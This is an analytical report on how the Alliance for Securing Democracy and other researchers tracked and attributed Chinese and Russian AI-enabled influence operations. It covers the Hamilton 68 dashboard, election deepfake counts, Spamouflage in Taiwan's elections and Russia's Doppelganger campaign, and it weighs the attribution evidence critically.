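# The Alliance for Securing Democracy's analysis of Chinese and Russian AI-enabled influence operations

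## What the Alliance for Securing Democracy was and how it collected evidence

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) was a research and advocacy group in Washington that tracked attempts by Russia, China and Iran to interfere in democracies. It began work in July 2017, after US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. It was part of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a think tank focused on US-European relations. A Reuters story in Fortune (2017) described it as a "bipartisan, transatlantic project", and its advisory council included former national security officials from both major US parties.

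ASD mainly studied influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. An operation is AI-enabled when the people running it use generative AI at some stage, whether to write or translate text, make images or video, or write code. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. ASD published fairly little original research on AI. Its writing on the subject was mostly short commentary, handbooks and newsletters, which often relayed findings from companies, governments and journalists. It had much longer experience of collecting evidence about propaganda on social media, and some of that experience was painful.

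ASD no longer exists as a separate body. On 4 December 2025 it announced that it would merge with the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD-US), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, on 1 January 2026. In ASD's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, managing director David Salvo called this "ASD's end as a formal initiative". In its press release, ISD (2025) said one reason for the merger was that the field had been "significantly weakened" as the need for it grew.

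Several ASD staff moved to ISD. Salvo now runs transatlantic policy at ISD-US, where Bret Schafer, who led ASD's work on information manipulation, is a senior director, according to his staff profile (ISD's *Bret Schafer*). Peter Benzoni, who built the Information Laundromat, a tool for finding copied articles, also moved, and the tool is now based at ISD, according to ISD's *Peter Benzoni*. In July 2026, ISD relaunched ASD's database of interference incidents as the Authoritarian Interference Tracker. It launched with Iran added and more than 290 incidents from 2022 onwards (ISD 2026). ASD has left its old website online as an archive.

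### Five questions, in order

Suppose a video of a candidate admitting to fraud appears a week before an election, and several hundred accounts share it. Before calling this a foreign, AI-enabled influence operation, an analyst has to answer five questions:

1. Is the content AI-made?
2. Who posted it?
3. Are the accounts that spread it coordinated?
4. Does a state direct them?
5. Did real people see it?

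Each needs a different kind of evidence. To show that AI made the video, the analyst might run a forensic test or find the genuine footage that the forger started from. To find the poster, the analyst looks for the earliest copy. Signs of coordination include identical text posted within the same minute, or accounts that mostly repost one another. State direction is much harder to establish from outside, and the best evidence (payment records, leaked documents, the login data that platforms hold) is usually not public. The evidence for an audience is authentic engagement, meaning views, replies and shares from people who are not part of the operation.

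Attribution means establishing who made or directed a piece of content or a network, and with what confidence. A network is state-linked only if evidence ties it to a government or its contractors. Fake content, coordinated accounts and messages that serve a government's interests are not enough to show this link. A local supporter may have made a fake video, a domestic party may be paying for several hundred coordinated accounts, and an account may repeat Moscow's line every day because its owner believes it.

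ISD's rules for the successor tracker, *The Authoritarian Interference Tracker and Its Data*, use a looser definition of "state-sponsored" that also covers actors "in material alignment with" a government. An incident must have at least two independent sources of attribution to be included. AI models first score news articles for relevance and attribution, then an editor and a reviewer check each candidate. This is a sensible way to build a catalogue, but the catalogue relies on other people's judgments about state direction and is only as reliable as those judgments.

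### Hamilton 68

ASD's best-known tool, the Hamilton 68 dashboard, ran into trouble over this difference between alignment and direction. It launched in August 2017 and was named after the Federalist Paper in which Alexander Hamilton warned of foreign meddling. It followed 600 Twitter accounts and displayed the hashtags, topics and links that they were tweeting most, or that had risen fastest, over the previous 48 hours. The German Marshall Fund's launch post, *Hamilton 68*, promised "a near real-time look" at Russian propaganda and disinformation.

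The German Marshall Fund's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* describes three starting points for finding accounts. The researchers looked for users who had pushed disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, followers of users who openly professed to be pro-Russian, and accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others in these circles. This gave them networks of thousands of accounts, which they had to narrow down. They scored each account on how many interactions it received from the rest of its network and how many it sent, and then on "in-groupness", which compares an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. Accounts with high in-groupness most resembled the ones the researchers had started from.

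This method measures resemblance, so a retired person in Florida who spends all day retweeting the right accounts can score as highly as an employee of a Russian troll farm. The methodology paper acknowledged that the list included people whom Russian messaging had influenced and who might not know they were part of anything.

ASD kept the list secret. It said that exposed accounts would change their behaviour and make the dashboard useless, and that it would not risk wrongly naming even one person. Meduza (2017), an independent Russian news outlet, objected to the secrecy the day after the launch. The methodology paper put the list's accuracy at 98% or better, so up to 12 of the 600 accounts may not have belonged on it. Accuracy here meant relevance to Russian influence activity, a much weaker standard than control by Russia, and nobody outside ASD could test the figure without the names.

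In late 2017, Twitter staff identified the 644 accounts behind the Alliance's dashboard by tracing its requests to the company's API, the interface through which outside programs request tweets. Only 36 of the accounts were registered in Russia, and many of those had ties to RT. The journalist Matt Taibbi published the internal emails in Racket News in January 2023 as part of the Twitter Files. In them, one employee judged the accounts "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", and Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained that the dashboard would take conservative conversations "and accuse them of being Russian". Taibbi called the project a scam. The Daily Dot also reported the count of 36.

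That number needs some care because country of registration is poor evidence of who runs an account. A Russian operator can sign up through a server abroad, and a private citizen in Moscow may have nothing to do with the Kremlin. Taibbi also stresses that 86% of the accounts tweeted in English, but one would expect that of a dashboard for English-language operations. The emails do establish that Twitter, which had far better data than ASD, looked at the list and saw mostly real people in the United States, Canada and Britain.

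The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) replied in a fact sheet, correctly, that it had never described all the accounts as Russian-controlled. The launch post said that some users acted "on their own initiative". About six months later, the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* repeated that many of the accounts were not in Russia and that no single entity controlled the network. ASD blamed journalists and politicians for dropping these caveats.

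Still, ASD had helped them to do so. Racket News' *Hamilton 68* points out that the original page headed half of the display "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls", a label that left out the sincere users described in the methodology. In 2017 the researchers also wrote that they had manually reviewed the final list, and they based the 98% figure partly on that review. But in the fact sheet, ASD wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Perhaps someone had only skimmed the list for obvious noise, in which case the 98% figure was much less reliable than it seemed.

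Many news outlets cited the dashboard as evidence of a Russian push behind #ReleaseTheMemo, a January 2018 hashtag calling for the release of a Republican memo on FBI surveillance. ASD later pointed to Twitter data showing over 5,000 mentions by accounts that the company tied to foreign operations, so there was some foreign activity. But ASD itself estimated that Russian-linked actors made up "a very, very small percentage" of the engagement. The dashboard could not have measured that share, because it counted hashtags only among the 600 accounts it tracked, not across Twitter as a whole.

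The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) closed Hamilton 68 in December 2018. Its replacement, Hamilton 2.0, appeared in 2019 and followed only official and state media accounts. ASD published the list of these accounts, so anyone could now check the sample. By autumn 2023 it was tracking more than 1,300 accounts, channels and pages that it could directly attribute to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian governments or their media, although it had lost access to X (formerly Twitter) data that July. On the dashboard's page, ASD also warned readers not to treat a person as part of state propaganda because a state account had retweeted them. From April 2025, the dashboard displayed only the latest 30 days of data because of rising costs.

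The new design included only accounts already known to be state-directed. This made it more reliable, but it left out covert networks, which are the most likely to use AI to disguise themselves.

### What ASD expected AI to change

By early 2024, the worry had moved from bots to generative AI. Gorman and Levine (2024) wrote *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* for American election officials, who often run local elections with little money and even less technical help. One of the two had directed elections in Ada County, Idaho.

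First, Gorman and Levine expected AI to make deception easier and more fluent. A language model can write a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful link) for someone who speaks little English, without the mistakes in grammar and word choice that used to give foreign senders away. It can also write these emails in bulk. Gorman and Levine imagined an adversary posing as a state election office and writing to every county, or overwhelming a small office with automated requests for public records. They did not expect AI to stop people voting or to corrupt the count where officials keep paper ballots and audit the results.

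They worried at least as much about perception hacking, in which an attacker only has to make people think an attack has happened and doesn't need to break into anything. A fabricated screenshot of a breached voter database might work if enough people saw it. Although the handbook doesn't make this point, analysts who overstate a foreign operation can therefore help the attacker.

The liar's dividend is the advantage that people embarrassed by genuine evidence gain once everyone knows convincing fakes exist, because they can dismiss the evidence as AI-generated. For election officials, the danger is that a losing candidate could use this excuse to reject real proof of a fair count. An analyst checking whether content is AI-made therefore has to avoid both accepting a fake as real and dismissing a real recording as fake.

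The handbook combined a forecast with advice, and its figures came from other sources. The security firm Darktrace, for instance, had observed a 135% rise in "novel social engineering" attacks in early 2023, at about the time that ChatGPT became popular. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show that ChatGPT caused the rise. The best concrete case was in Slovakia, where a deepfake recording spread two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, the party leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Fact-checkers debunked it, but by then millions had heard it. Gorman and Levine do not say who made the recording, and nothing in their account shows that it was a foreign operation.

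### Counting deepfakes: the Spitting Images tracker

The Slovak recording was also a starting point for a more systematic collection, a map of election deepfakes. GMF Technology, a separate GMF programme that worked with ASD, ran the map, and Gorman led the project. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, the project's landing page, gives the map's start date as 1 September 2023, about a month before the Slovak vote.

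According to its methodology page, the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* included only audio, video, images or a mixture of them. Each item had to show a politician's likeness, come from a candidate or party, or otherwise relate directly to an election. It also had to have drawn enough attention online to attract international media coverage or a fact-check. If only a small or local outlet had reported an item, the team looked for the original and a second source. Deepfakes that pushed the same story at about the same time counted as one instance. The team noted where the use of AI was disputed and deleted any item that turned out to be authentic. It found cases through Google news alerts, public incident databases and tips.

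The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. There was a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023. Audio appeared in 69% of instances, video in 55% and still images in 20%.

Those three shares sum to 144% because some instances count under more than one media type. A fake video with a cloned voice, for example, counts under both video and audio. GMF reports that 44% of instances combined media types, chiefly audio with video, which would explain the extra 44 points if each combined exactly two types. At least a quarter of all instances (69% minus 44%) were therefore audio alone, like the Slovak clip.

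The 39% figure is easier to misread because it is the share of elections in which the team found at least one case that met its rules, and those rules include a candidate's own AI campaign art as well as a forged confession. GMF notes that many of the images were not believable and that artistic promotion featured in the data as much as deceit did. The figure also doesn't measure any effect on votes. According to Biometric Update, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated misinformation had affected the British, French or European Union elections of 2024.

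The tracker had 36 cases for the American elections of 2024 and 4 for the British one. The team concentrated on English-language media, with only selected examples in other languages, which must favour countries that the English-language press covers closely. But language alone cannot explain this gap, because Britain speaks English too. A likelier source of bias is press attention. The world's press follows an American presidential race for a year or more, and a fake that would pass unnoticed in a British constituency becomes international news when it concerns a US candidate. The Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, compared with the tracker's 4. Some of that difference may come from definitions, since GMF merges related fakes into one instance. Even so, it suggests that the tracker missed British cases, and it may have missed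 more in countries whose languages the team did not search. Part of the American lead may be real, since the United States is a much larger country and held many more contests that year.

Private messaging also hides cases. Many of the deepfakes on the map spread first through WhatsApp groups, where researchers cannot easily look for the earliest copy, and others presumably never left those groups. Those that did surface were included only if they attracted press attention, so the sample is weak evidence of how far a typical deepfake travels.

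Two further limits matter more for the study of Chinese and Russian operations. The tracker leaves out AI-written text, so a network that used a chatbot to write ten thousand comments would not appear on it. GMF also did not set out to attribute cases to states. The team recorded the type of media, the dates, the election, the content and the press coverage, but not who was behind each item, so a fake from a Russian contractor would go into the same total as one from a rival candidate's volunteer.

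## Attributing AI-generated content to China: Taiwan's 2024 election and Spamouflage

In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, the Alliance for Securing Democracy published an article by Dylan Welch about China's attempts to influence the vote. Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which holds that Taiwan is already a sovereign country, nominated Lai Ching-te, vice-president to the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Beijing preferred the Kuomintang (KMT), which is more willing to deal with the mainland. Ko Wen-je, a former mayor of Taipei, ran for the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP).

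Welch traced Chinese social media campaigns in Taiwan back to at least 2016. The early ones were clumsy, such as the claim that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics. Later ones exploited existing disputes among Taiwanese people, and Chinese officials paid local influencers and marketing firms to take part. Welch thought generative AI was perhaps the most worrying addition and gave two examples. In a set of videos, Tsai and Lai seemed to recommend cryptocurrency investments. The videos used cloned voices, with lip movements altered to match, and included links for viewers to "invest". In an audio clip, Ko seemed to accuse Lai of paying people to attend his events.

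Taiwanese authorities judged both to be fake. Welch admitted that there was "no concrete evidence yet" linking them to China, but concluded that their alignment with Chinese interests "strongly suggests official state involvement". ASD had been criticized over Hamilton 68 for inferring state direction from alignment with a state's interests, and the inference is weak here too.

### Two fakes with no known maker

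The fact that a fake serves Beijing's interests is evidence of Beijing's involvement only if the fake would have been less likely to appear without that involvement. This is hard to show during an election season, because anything that embarrasses the ruling DPP suits not only Beijing but also the opposition KMT and TPP, and any Taiwanese voter who is tired of the government.

Fraud is a more mundane explanation for the cryptocurrency videos. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau said the aim was to trick people into fraudulent investments, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, and the video carried an advertisement asking for US$250. The videos had the familiar face and link that a swindler needs, but a propagandist would have little use for the link. It is also unclear how a president's investment tip would cost her party votes, unless many people lost money and blamed her.

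The Japan Times (2023), however, reported that the fake Tsai used a term common in China but rare in Taiwan, and that the bureau thought Chinese agents might have made the video. The term suggests that the scriptwriter was from the mainland, but a mainland fraudster could have used it too, so fraud remains the likelier explanation.

The Ko clip is harder to attribute. In *Seeing is not believing*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Li (2023) traced it to August 2023, when several media outlets received an email promising "an inside story" about Lai's recent visit to the United States. In the attached recording, which lasted about 58 seconds, a voice like Ko's claimed that Lai's team had paid people 800 dollars each to come to a welcoming party. The TPP denied that Ko had said this and took the file to Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, which found that the voice was most likely synthetic.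 Investigators used American detection software, according to 404 Media's *Taiwan Claims Deepfake Audio Is Defaming a Presidential Candidate*.

These findings address whether AI made the clip but don't identify who sent it. In a separate case, involving a false story about wiretapping, a prosecutor quoted in the Taipei Times' *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert* suspected a foreign source hiding behind a virtual private network (VPN). The clip also hurt Ko, who complained that it defamed him. Damage to both men would have benefited a KMT supporter as well as Beijing.

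Another fake from the same campaign shows how wrong it can be to guess a video's source from the side it appears to support. In a TikTok video, China's leader Xi Jinping seemed to tell the Taiwanese to cherish their right to vote. Some users added text presenting it as a sign of Xi's goodwill towards the election and support for KMT and TPP candidates. Li found that one of the earliest accounts to post the video regularly mocked Xi, and that it had probably begun as a joke at his expense.

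Welch also cited Base 311, a Chinese military unit that specialises in political and psychological warfare. In 2018 the unit published an article with China's National University of Defense Technology on using deepfakes and big-data analysis for propaganda while obscuring where the content came from. Part of the Chinese military was therefore interested in deepfakes five years before the election, which makes Chinese use of them somewhat more likely in general. But nothing connects the unit to either fake, and by 2023 almost anyone could make deepfakes. The Taiwan FactCheck Center tested readily available software and found that a user could make a good AI film in under thirty minutes, according to *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024).

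### The "Secret History" and Microsoft's finding

Stronger attributions followed in early 2024. They tied the content to a known network of accounts and then that network to the Chinese state, links that Welch lacked for the two fakes.

The best-documented case is a 318-page e-book called *The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen*, which accused the president of corruption and promiscuity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024) describes how fake accounts began flooding X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and other platforms with posts about the book on 2 January, eleven days before the vote. On YouTube, linked channels posted at least 490 videos about it between 4 and 10 January, when YouTube suspended them all. In many videos on social media, AI-generated hosts read the book aloud. At least one host appeared to be a talking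 avatar from D-ID, an American company that offers that presenter only to paying subscribers.

GMF's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, a report by the fund's Indo-Pacific programme, not ASD, describes the e-book itself as AI-generated. It gives no evidence for this, and both ASPI and the Taiwan FactCheck Center documented the use of AI only in the videos.

ASPI tied the campaign to Spamouflage, a large pro-China network of fake accounts that other researchers call Dragonbridge or Storm-1376. The book's uploader had removed most of its metadata, but a trace remained of WPS, a word processor few people use outside mainland China. The uploader had put the book on Zenodo, a research data repository where Spamouflage had earlier placed a fake paper claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. Accounts attacking Lai at the time had also taken part in older Spamouflage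 campaigns against the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng and the businessman Guo Wengui. These accounts mostly posted between 9am and 9pm Beijing time.

Anyone can install WPS, so its use is weak evidence. The posting hours rule out an office in California but not one in Taiwan, which shares Beijing's time zone. The accounts' history is much better evidence, because a Taiwanese impostor would hardly have spent years attacking Beijing's critics first. ASPI judged the link to Spamouflage "very likely", which seems about right. By contrast, Bloomberg's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024) relied on an unnamed security official, who gave the public little to check.

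In April, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) attributed several more items to the same network. The previous December, the network had promoted AI-made memes that accused Lai of embezzlement and counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP. The memes used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Taiwan. On election day, the network posted audio of Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics firm Foxconn, endorsing another candidate, though Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. Microsoft said it had never before seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

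Microsoft explained little about how it had tied the accounts to the network. It called the voice in the Gou audio "likely AI-generated" because Gou had made no such statement, but that shows only that the recording was fake, and a good impressionist could have made it. Microsoft found that the network had created content in at least two campaigns and only amplified several other pieces, so an AI fake that Spamouflage shared may have come from someone else.

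The more sophisticated Chinese operation that ASPI found did not require AI. On 7 January an anonymous user of a hacking forum uploaded a fake DNA test that supposedly proved Lai had an illegitimate child. Fake accounts mentioned it nearly 20,000 times, including over 13,000 times on the eve of the vote. ASPI linked these accounts to a different China-based network, which Meta had exposed in 2023, because almost all of the accounts on X had retweeted a known member of that network. Li likewise found in December that most false images and videos were "cheap fakes", meaning old footage with a new caption or ordinary photo editing.

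The influence operations seem to have changed few votes. Lai won with 40% of the vote, according to *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, by Hung, Fu and colleagues. The DPP lost its parliamentary majority, but ASPI thought discontent over living costs and domestic policy was a more likely cause than Chinese propaganda. Microsoft titled its page on AI and the election "AI surges (but fails to sway)" and said YouTube had acted on the Gou audio before many users heard it.

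### How Spamouflage works and who runs it

The second step, linking the network to the Chinese state, relies largely on Meta's findings. Researchers at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, named Spamouflage in 2019, and for years the platforms removed pieces of it without knowing how they fitted together. In August 2023, *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) announced that Meta had for the first time confirmed that the pieces were one operation and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

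Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts linked to Spamouflage, according to its *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey et al., 2023). The operation was also active on more than 50 platforms and forums, including X, YouTube, Reddit, a Nigerian forum and, apparently, TripAdvisor. It praised China and attacked the United States and Beijing's critics, mostly in Chinese and English, with occasional posts in Welsh and Latin.

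Operators ran the accounts in clusters from different parts of China. Each cluster posted in shifts, with bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, and breaks for lunch and supper. Clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers to hide their location. They also posted the same text, including comments about the writer's own life that hundreds of accounts repeated word for word. Some operators pasted a serial number along with the comment, presumably from a numbered list. From this, Nimmo and colleagues inferred that one centre supplied internet access and content to offices around the country.

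The operators usually posted an article on small sites first, then shared the link from accounts on larger ones. A single account might post the same article five to ten times over a few days. This made the articles hard to remove completely, because dozens of platforms would have had to act. Nimmo and colleagues suspected, however, that the operators were just trying to meet a quota. Their quality control was very poor. They bought used Facebook Pages and often left them unchanged, so a Page that had advertised lingerie in Chinese switched to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

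The Pages had about 560,000 followers, but most were probably fake accounts from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil that came with the Pages. None of those countries was a target. Fewer than ten accounts had joined the Groups. Meta found no evidence of substantial engagement from real communities on its services.

The shifts and shared servers are good evidence of a paid, centrally managed workforce in China, but they don't show who paid it. Meta linked individuals behind the network to Chinese law enforcement, but did not name them or describe the link, so outsiders cannot check its finding. Separately, ASPI notes that the US Department of Justice has published internal communications showing the network coordinating with other Chinese government bodies. Together, Meta's finding and these communications make a strong case that the Chinese state directs Spamouflage.

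Welch argued that China's operations had become larger and more sophisticated, citing Meta's recent takedown of the "largest-ever such Chinese influence campaign." The description suggests that this was the August takedown, which supports only the claim about size.

### Fake American voters

Spamouflage's operators later put more work into some of their personas. They have also used ChatGPT, but most of what is known about their approach to American voters comes from watching the accounts. Graphika's *The #Americans* (September 2024) identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans or as US-focused activists. One claimed to be an anti-war campaigner and explained a three-week silence as a "depression relapse". The accounts criticised Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, partly with images that Graphika judged almost certainly AI-generated. The operators seemed more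 interested in discrediting American politics than in electing anyone.

Graphika relied on evidence that outsiders can partly check. The accounts reposted one another and shared cartoons that Microsoft, ISD and the security firm Recorded Future had each identified as Spamouflage material. Some operators also made mistakes. A supposed journalism student with "no home in America" twice posted the Chinese words for "hydro bill" and then deleted them. Another account advertised a group on X with an automatic caption in Chinese, which suggests its owner was using X in Chinese. Eleven of the group's 25 members were among the 15 accounts.

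These accounts found almost no audience among real people discussing the election. The exception was Harlan Report, a separate persona with accounts on several platforms. On X it had presented itself as a veteran in New York, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, then a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. One of its TikTok videos, which mocked Biden, drew 1.5 million views. Its videos were typically short clips of real television news with a caption across the top, so AI may not have contributed to that success. The view count also doesn't show how many viewers were American or voted.

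Graphika attributed Spamouflage to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence, a term it reserves for assessments based on several trusted sources that it can fully corroborate. It said it could not confidently place the persona Abby News in the operation, even though Abby News had posted nearly identical videos within hours of Harlan Report. By this standard, a fit with Chinese interests would not have been enough on its own to attribute the two Taiwanese fakes to China.

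ASD itself published little about Spamouflage. The clearest example is the Alabama entry in *The State(s) of Foreign Information Operations* (Sikora and Schafer, 2025), a survey that described one foreign operation for each US state and the District of Columbia. The entry covered Spamouflage's attacks on Barry Moore, a Republican congressman. Dozens of fake accounts abused him for supporting Israel, often in antisemitic language, and real users engaged with some of the posts. Sikora and Schafer credited all of this information to Microsoft and didn't mention AI in the entry. They counted China as the actor in 14 of the 51 cases and Russia in 26, but warned that they had picked cases partly for variety, so the totals are weak evidence of which country is more active.

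### Taiwan's defences

Welch's account of how Taiwan responds to false content was better supported. A government Disinformation Coordination Team leads work across ministries to monitor and debunk it. Independent groups also investigate, and the government can use their findings to reach more people. Welch wanted more money for these groups, provided they stayed editorially independent, and suggested asking volunteers to report suspicious content. The platforms were the weak point because Meta, Google and X had cut the staff who dealt with disinformation, and X had restricted researchers' access to its data.

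This division of labour also helps with attribution. A government that blames China for a fake that hurts the ruling party has an obvious motive to do so, and an independent group that publishes its evidence can be more convincing. ASPI mainly credited such groups for Taiwan's success in 2024, and noted that they often investigate before government agencies can respond. GMF thought early detection had probably helped, but that Beijing also failed partly because the KMT had limited popularity.

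### Taiwan in 2025 and 2026

Since then, AI fakes have become more common in Taiwanese politics, and some now reach large audiences. In July 2025, AI-altered videos showed Tsai, by then out of office, endorsing a major recall vote. The videos drew thousands of interactions. Experts and officials suspected a coordinated campaign, but the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Tsai Ing-wen Used in Political Disinformation Campaign* (2025) called it only "possibly linked" to China. Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity expert described a coordinated Facebook campaign in June 2026 as a likely Chinese test run for that November's local elections.

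Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, Reuters). The bureau said China was using AI to make videos and to gather information on candidates, their policies and polls. The count includes content made without AI, and it relies on the bureau's own judgment of what is Chinese. Beijing has previously denied interfering in Taiwan's elections.

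Other evidence came from outside the government. SETN's *數千萬觀看！AI深偽片狂攻賴清德、沈伯洋 BBC找到背後「真正兇手」* (2026), a Taiwanese news story, summarises an investigation by the BBC and The Reporter, a Taiwanese outlet. They found a network that had spread more than 500 AI-faked videos, mostly attacking Lai and Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views. The use of simplified characters and posting during office hours pointed to a Chinese company, though a company may have various clients. Researchers at Vanderbilt University also described AI-generated personas promoting pro-Beijing messages, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

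Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based network, as part of a suspected Chinese campaign, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). SETN reports that all of them are now gone. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, studied suspected China-linked accounts on the same platform and found that posts from 100 of them had attracted over 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). View counts include repeat visits and views from fake accounts as well as from voters, but this is far more attention than Spamouflage received in 2023, when Meta found almost no engagement with it.

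Attribution remains difficult. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that Taiwanese police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation by 16 November and passed 145 of them, with 193 Taiwanese suspects, to judicial authorities. Asked whether the disinformation came from China, a senior officer said this was hard to determine because the people behind it used VPNs. Chew also describes posters praising Shen that spread across Facebook in October. A rival politician implied that Shen's own campaign had paid for them, while experts warned that disinformation can take the form of fake support. If both attacks on the DPP and praise for it can serve Beijing, an analyst can learn very little about a post's origin from which side it favours.

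The DPP won 10 of the 22 races for mayor and county chief on 28 November, twice its total four years earlier, according to УНН's *Правляча партія Тайваню здобула найкращий результат за десятиліття* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The operations did not stop the party from gaining ground, though it might have won more without them.

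## Tracing Russian campaigns: Doppelganger and copied RT articles

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign, begun in 2022 or earlier, that imitates real news sites and uses fake accounts to promote the copies. US investigators obtained its contractors' minutes, plans and invoices, whereas outsiders could not see who had ordered the Taiwanese fakes. Much of what is known about Doppelganger's management comes from the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a court for permission to seize 32 web domains.

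### How Doppelganger works

Three Russian organisations carried out the campaign. Social Design Agency (SDA), a public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns, and Structura, a technology company with experience of using bots, together made the imitation news sites. Ilya Gambashidze founded both companies, which occupy adjacent buildings in Moscow. ANO Dialog, set up in 2019 under the supervision of the Russian Presidential Administration and Moscow's city government, ran sites with original names that posed as independent outlets.

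The European Union imposed sanctions on all three in July 2023. The United States sanctioned SDA and Structura in March 2024. It sanctioned ANO Dialog that September, according to *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence campaigns.

The operators imitated newspapers by leasing domains that looked like the real ones, such as washingtonpost.pm. They copied the Washington Post's layout and logo and put real reporters' names and photographs on articles those reporters had not written, including one headlined "White House Miscalculated: Conflict with Ukraine Strengthens Russia". The menus and other links led to the genuine Post site.

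Anyone who typed in washingtonpost.pm found a blank page or an error message. Only full article addresses worked, and search engines generally did not list the site, so readers had to follow links from paid advertisements or from fake accounts posing as Americans, Germans or other locals. One SDA plan called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany combined. A manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians specified ten comments and three teasers for every article.

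Many of these links led to the fake article indirectly. Recorded Future's *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"* (2023) describes chains in which a link opened one website, which forwarded the reader to a second, which then forwarded them to the article. A social media platform checking the post would see only the first address. If the platform blocked that address, the operators could replace it and keep the article where it was. Recorded Future found more than 800 accounts spreading such links in a single campaign, which imitated three Ukrainian news outlets.

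ANO Dialog's best-known site was Reliable Recent News (RRN), which often carried the same articles as the imitations. A story about the killings in Bucha appeared on the same day in English on a fake Guardian, in Italian on a fake ANSA and in German on a fake Spiegel, and RRN ran it in six languages.

Recorded Future found that the Ukrainian campaign drew negligible views, likes, replies and shares. Yet SDA claimed in an internal document that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project" and listed 15 publications about it, including reports by Meta and the Washington Post. SDA was a contractor that had to show its client results, which may explain why it treated the exposure of a covert campaign as a success.

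### The evidence that the Kremlin directed it

Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The FBI agent identified "SVK" in these notes as Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. SVK gave instructions and judged ideas, and Gambashidze wrote down his reactions, such as "well received" and "need to work". At a July 2022 meeting, the participants chose Germany as their main target, and a later note reads, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

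The notes connect SDA to the Kremlin. The FBI also found invoices that connect SDA to the fake pages. At least 27 of its invoices were for translation, with file names that seemed to match headlines on the imitation sites. One from December 2023 listed six files, all of which matched articles on the fake Washington Post or a fake Fox News.

Other investigators had identified the same contractors by different methods. Meta named SDA and Structura in December 2022. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that a former ANO Dialog employee had updated the registration of a website whose login page redirected to an RRN address.

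The affidavit is limited as evidence because the agent had only to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and chose which notes to quote. The agent inferred who "SVK" is from initials and context, though the inference is a good one. The agent also read a line about having "reported to the President" as a reference to Vladimir Putin, but the line does not show what Putin was told or whether he approved anything. Several of the most alarming documents are proposals, including one for 200 fake Twitter accounts spread across the 50 American states, and a public relations firm may pitch far more than it delivers. Even so, the affidavit is much stronger evidence of state direction than exists for most influence operations.

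### How much of it AI made

Recorded Future argued early on that Doppelganger was using AI to write articles. It found six fake outlets that it linked to the campaign, three aimed at Americans and three at Germans, and judged that AI had probably written the articles on one of them, Election Watch. The detection tool ZeroGPT estimated that 66% of one article was machine-written. The analysts admitted that such tools are fairly unreliable, so they also read the articles. They noticed vague titles, frequent use of "moreover" and "furthermore", and final paragraphs that began "In conclusion".

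Many people write like that, especially in a second language. The analysts also noted that Election Watch had little political slant, which they thought might reflect AI authorship, but an employee summarising American news could produce the same effect. This evidence alone could justify calling AI authorship "likely", but not much more.

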